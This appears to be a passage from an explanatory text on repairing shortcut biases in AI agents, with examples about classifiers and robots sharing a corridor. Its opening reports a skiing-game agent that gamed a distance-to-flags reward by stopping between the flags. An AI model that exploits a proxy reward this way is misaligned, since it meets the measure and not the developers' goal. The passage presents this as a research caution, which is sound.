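Changing the reward is also risky. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they first added a reward based on the distance to the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, and it skied on only after the researchers added a reward for speed.

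More repairs are available for image classifiers. Delzer and Bender compared five, including retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of pictures and adding artificial pictures altered just enough to flip the classifier's decision. Adding the altered pictures improved performance on new data most consistently. Many of the repairs need labels for the pictures that break the usual pattern, and there were often too few of these pictures to choose good settings. Robot A's training data has no examples that break the pattern, so rebalancing it would achieve nothing. A simulator can generate the missing situations, an option that researchers with a fixed set of medical images don't have.

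Developers can also edit the network or its activations. For example, the weight edit described under steering removes information about the lamp from h2, so robot A ignores the lamp but still waits for teammates.

But suppose a teammate is inside, the lamp is on, and the sensor behind t fails and reads 0. The original robot observes g = 1, t = 0 and c = 1, scores −2 and waits. The repaired robot scores 2 and drives into its teammate. The lamp was a shortcut, but it was also a backup for the sensor. A stuck lamp and a failed sensor give the robot the same observation, so no policy that uses only this observation can handle both correctly. Before choosing a repair, a developer needs to know which fault is more common and which mistake is worse.

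Repairing a bias can also disrupt coordination with a partner that had adapted to it. If robot B learned to enter the corridor whenever the lamp was on, because A always waited then, both would enter after a repair to A alone. The developer should therefore test the repaired robot with old and new partners, both in ordinary situations and in those that exposed the bias.
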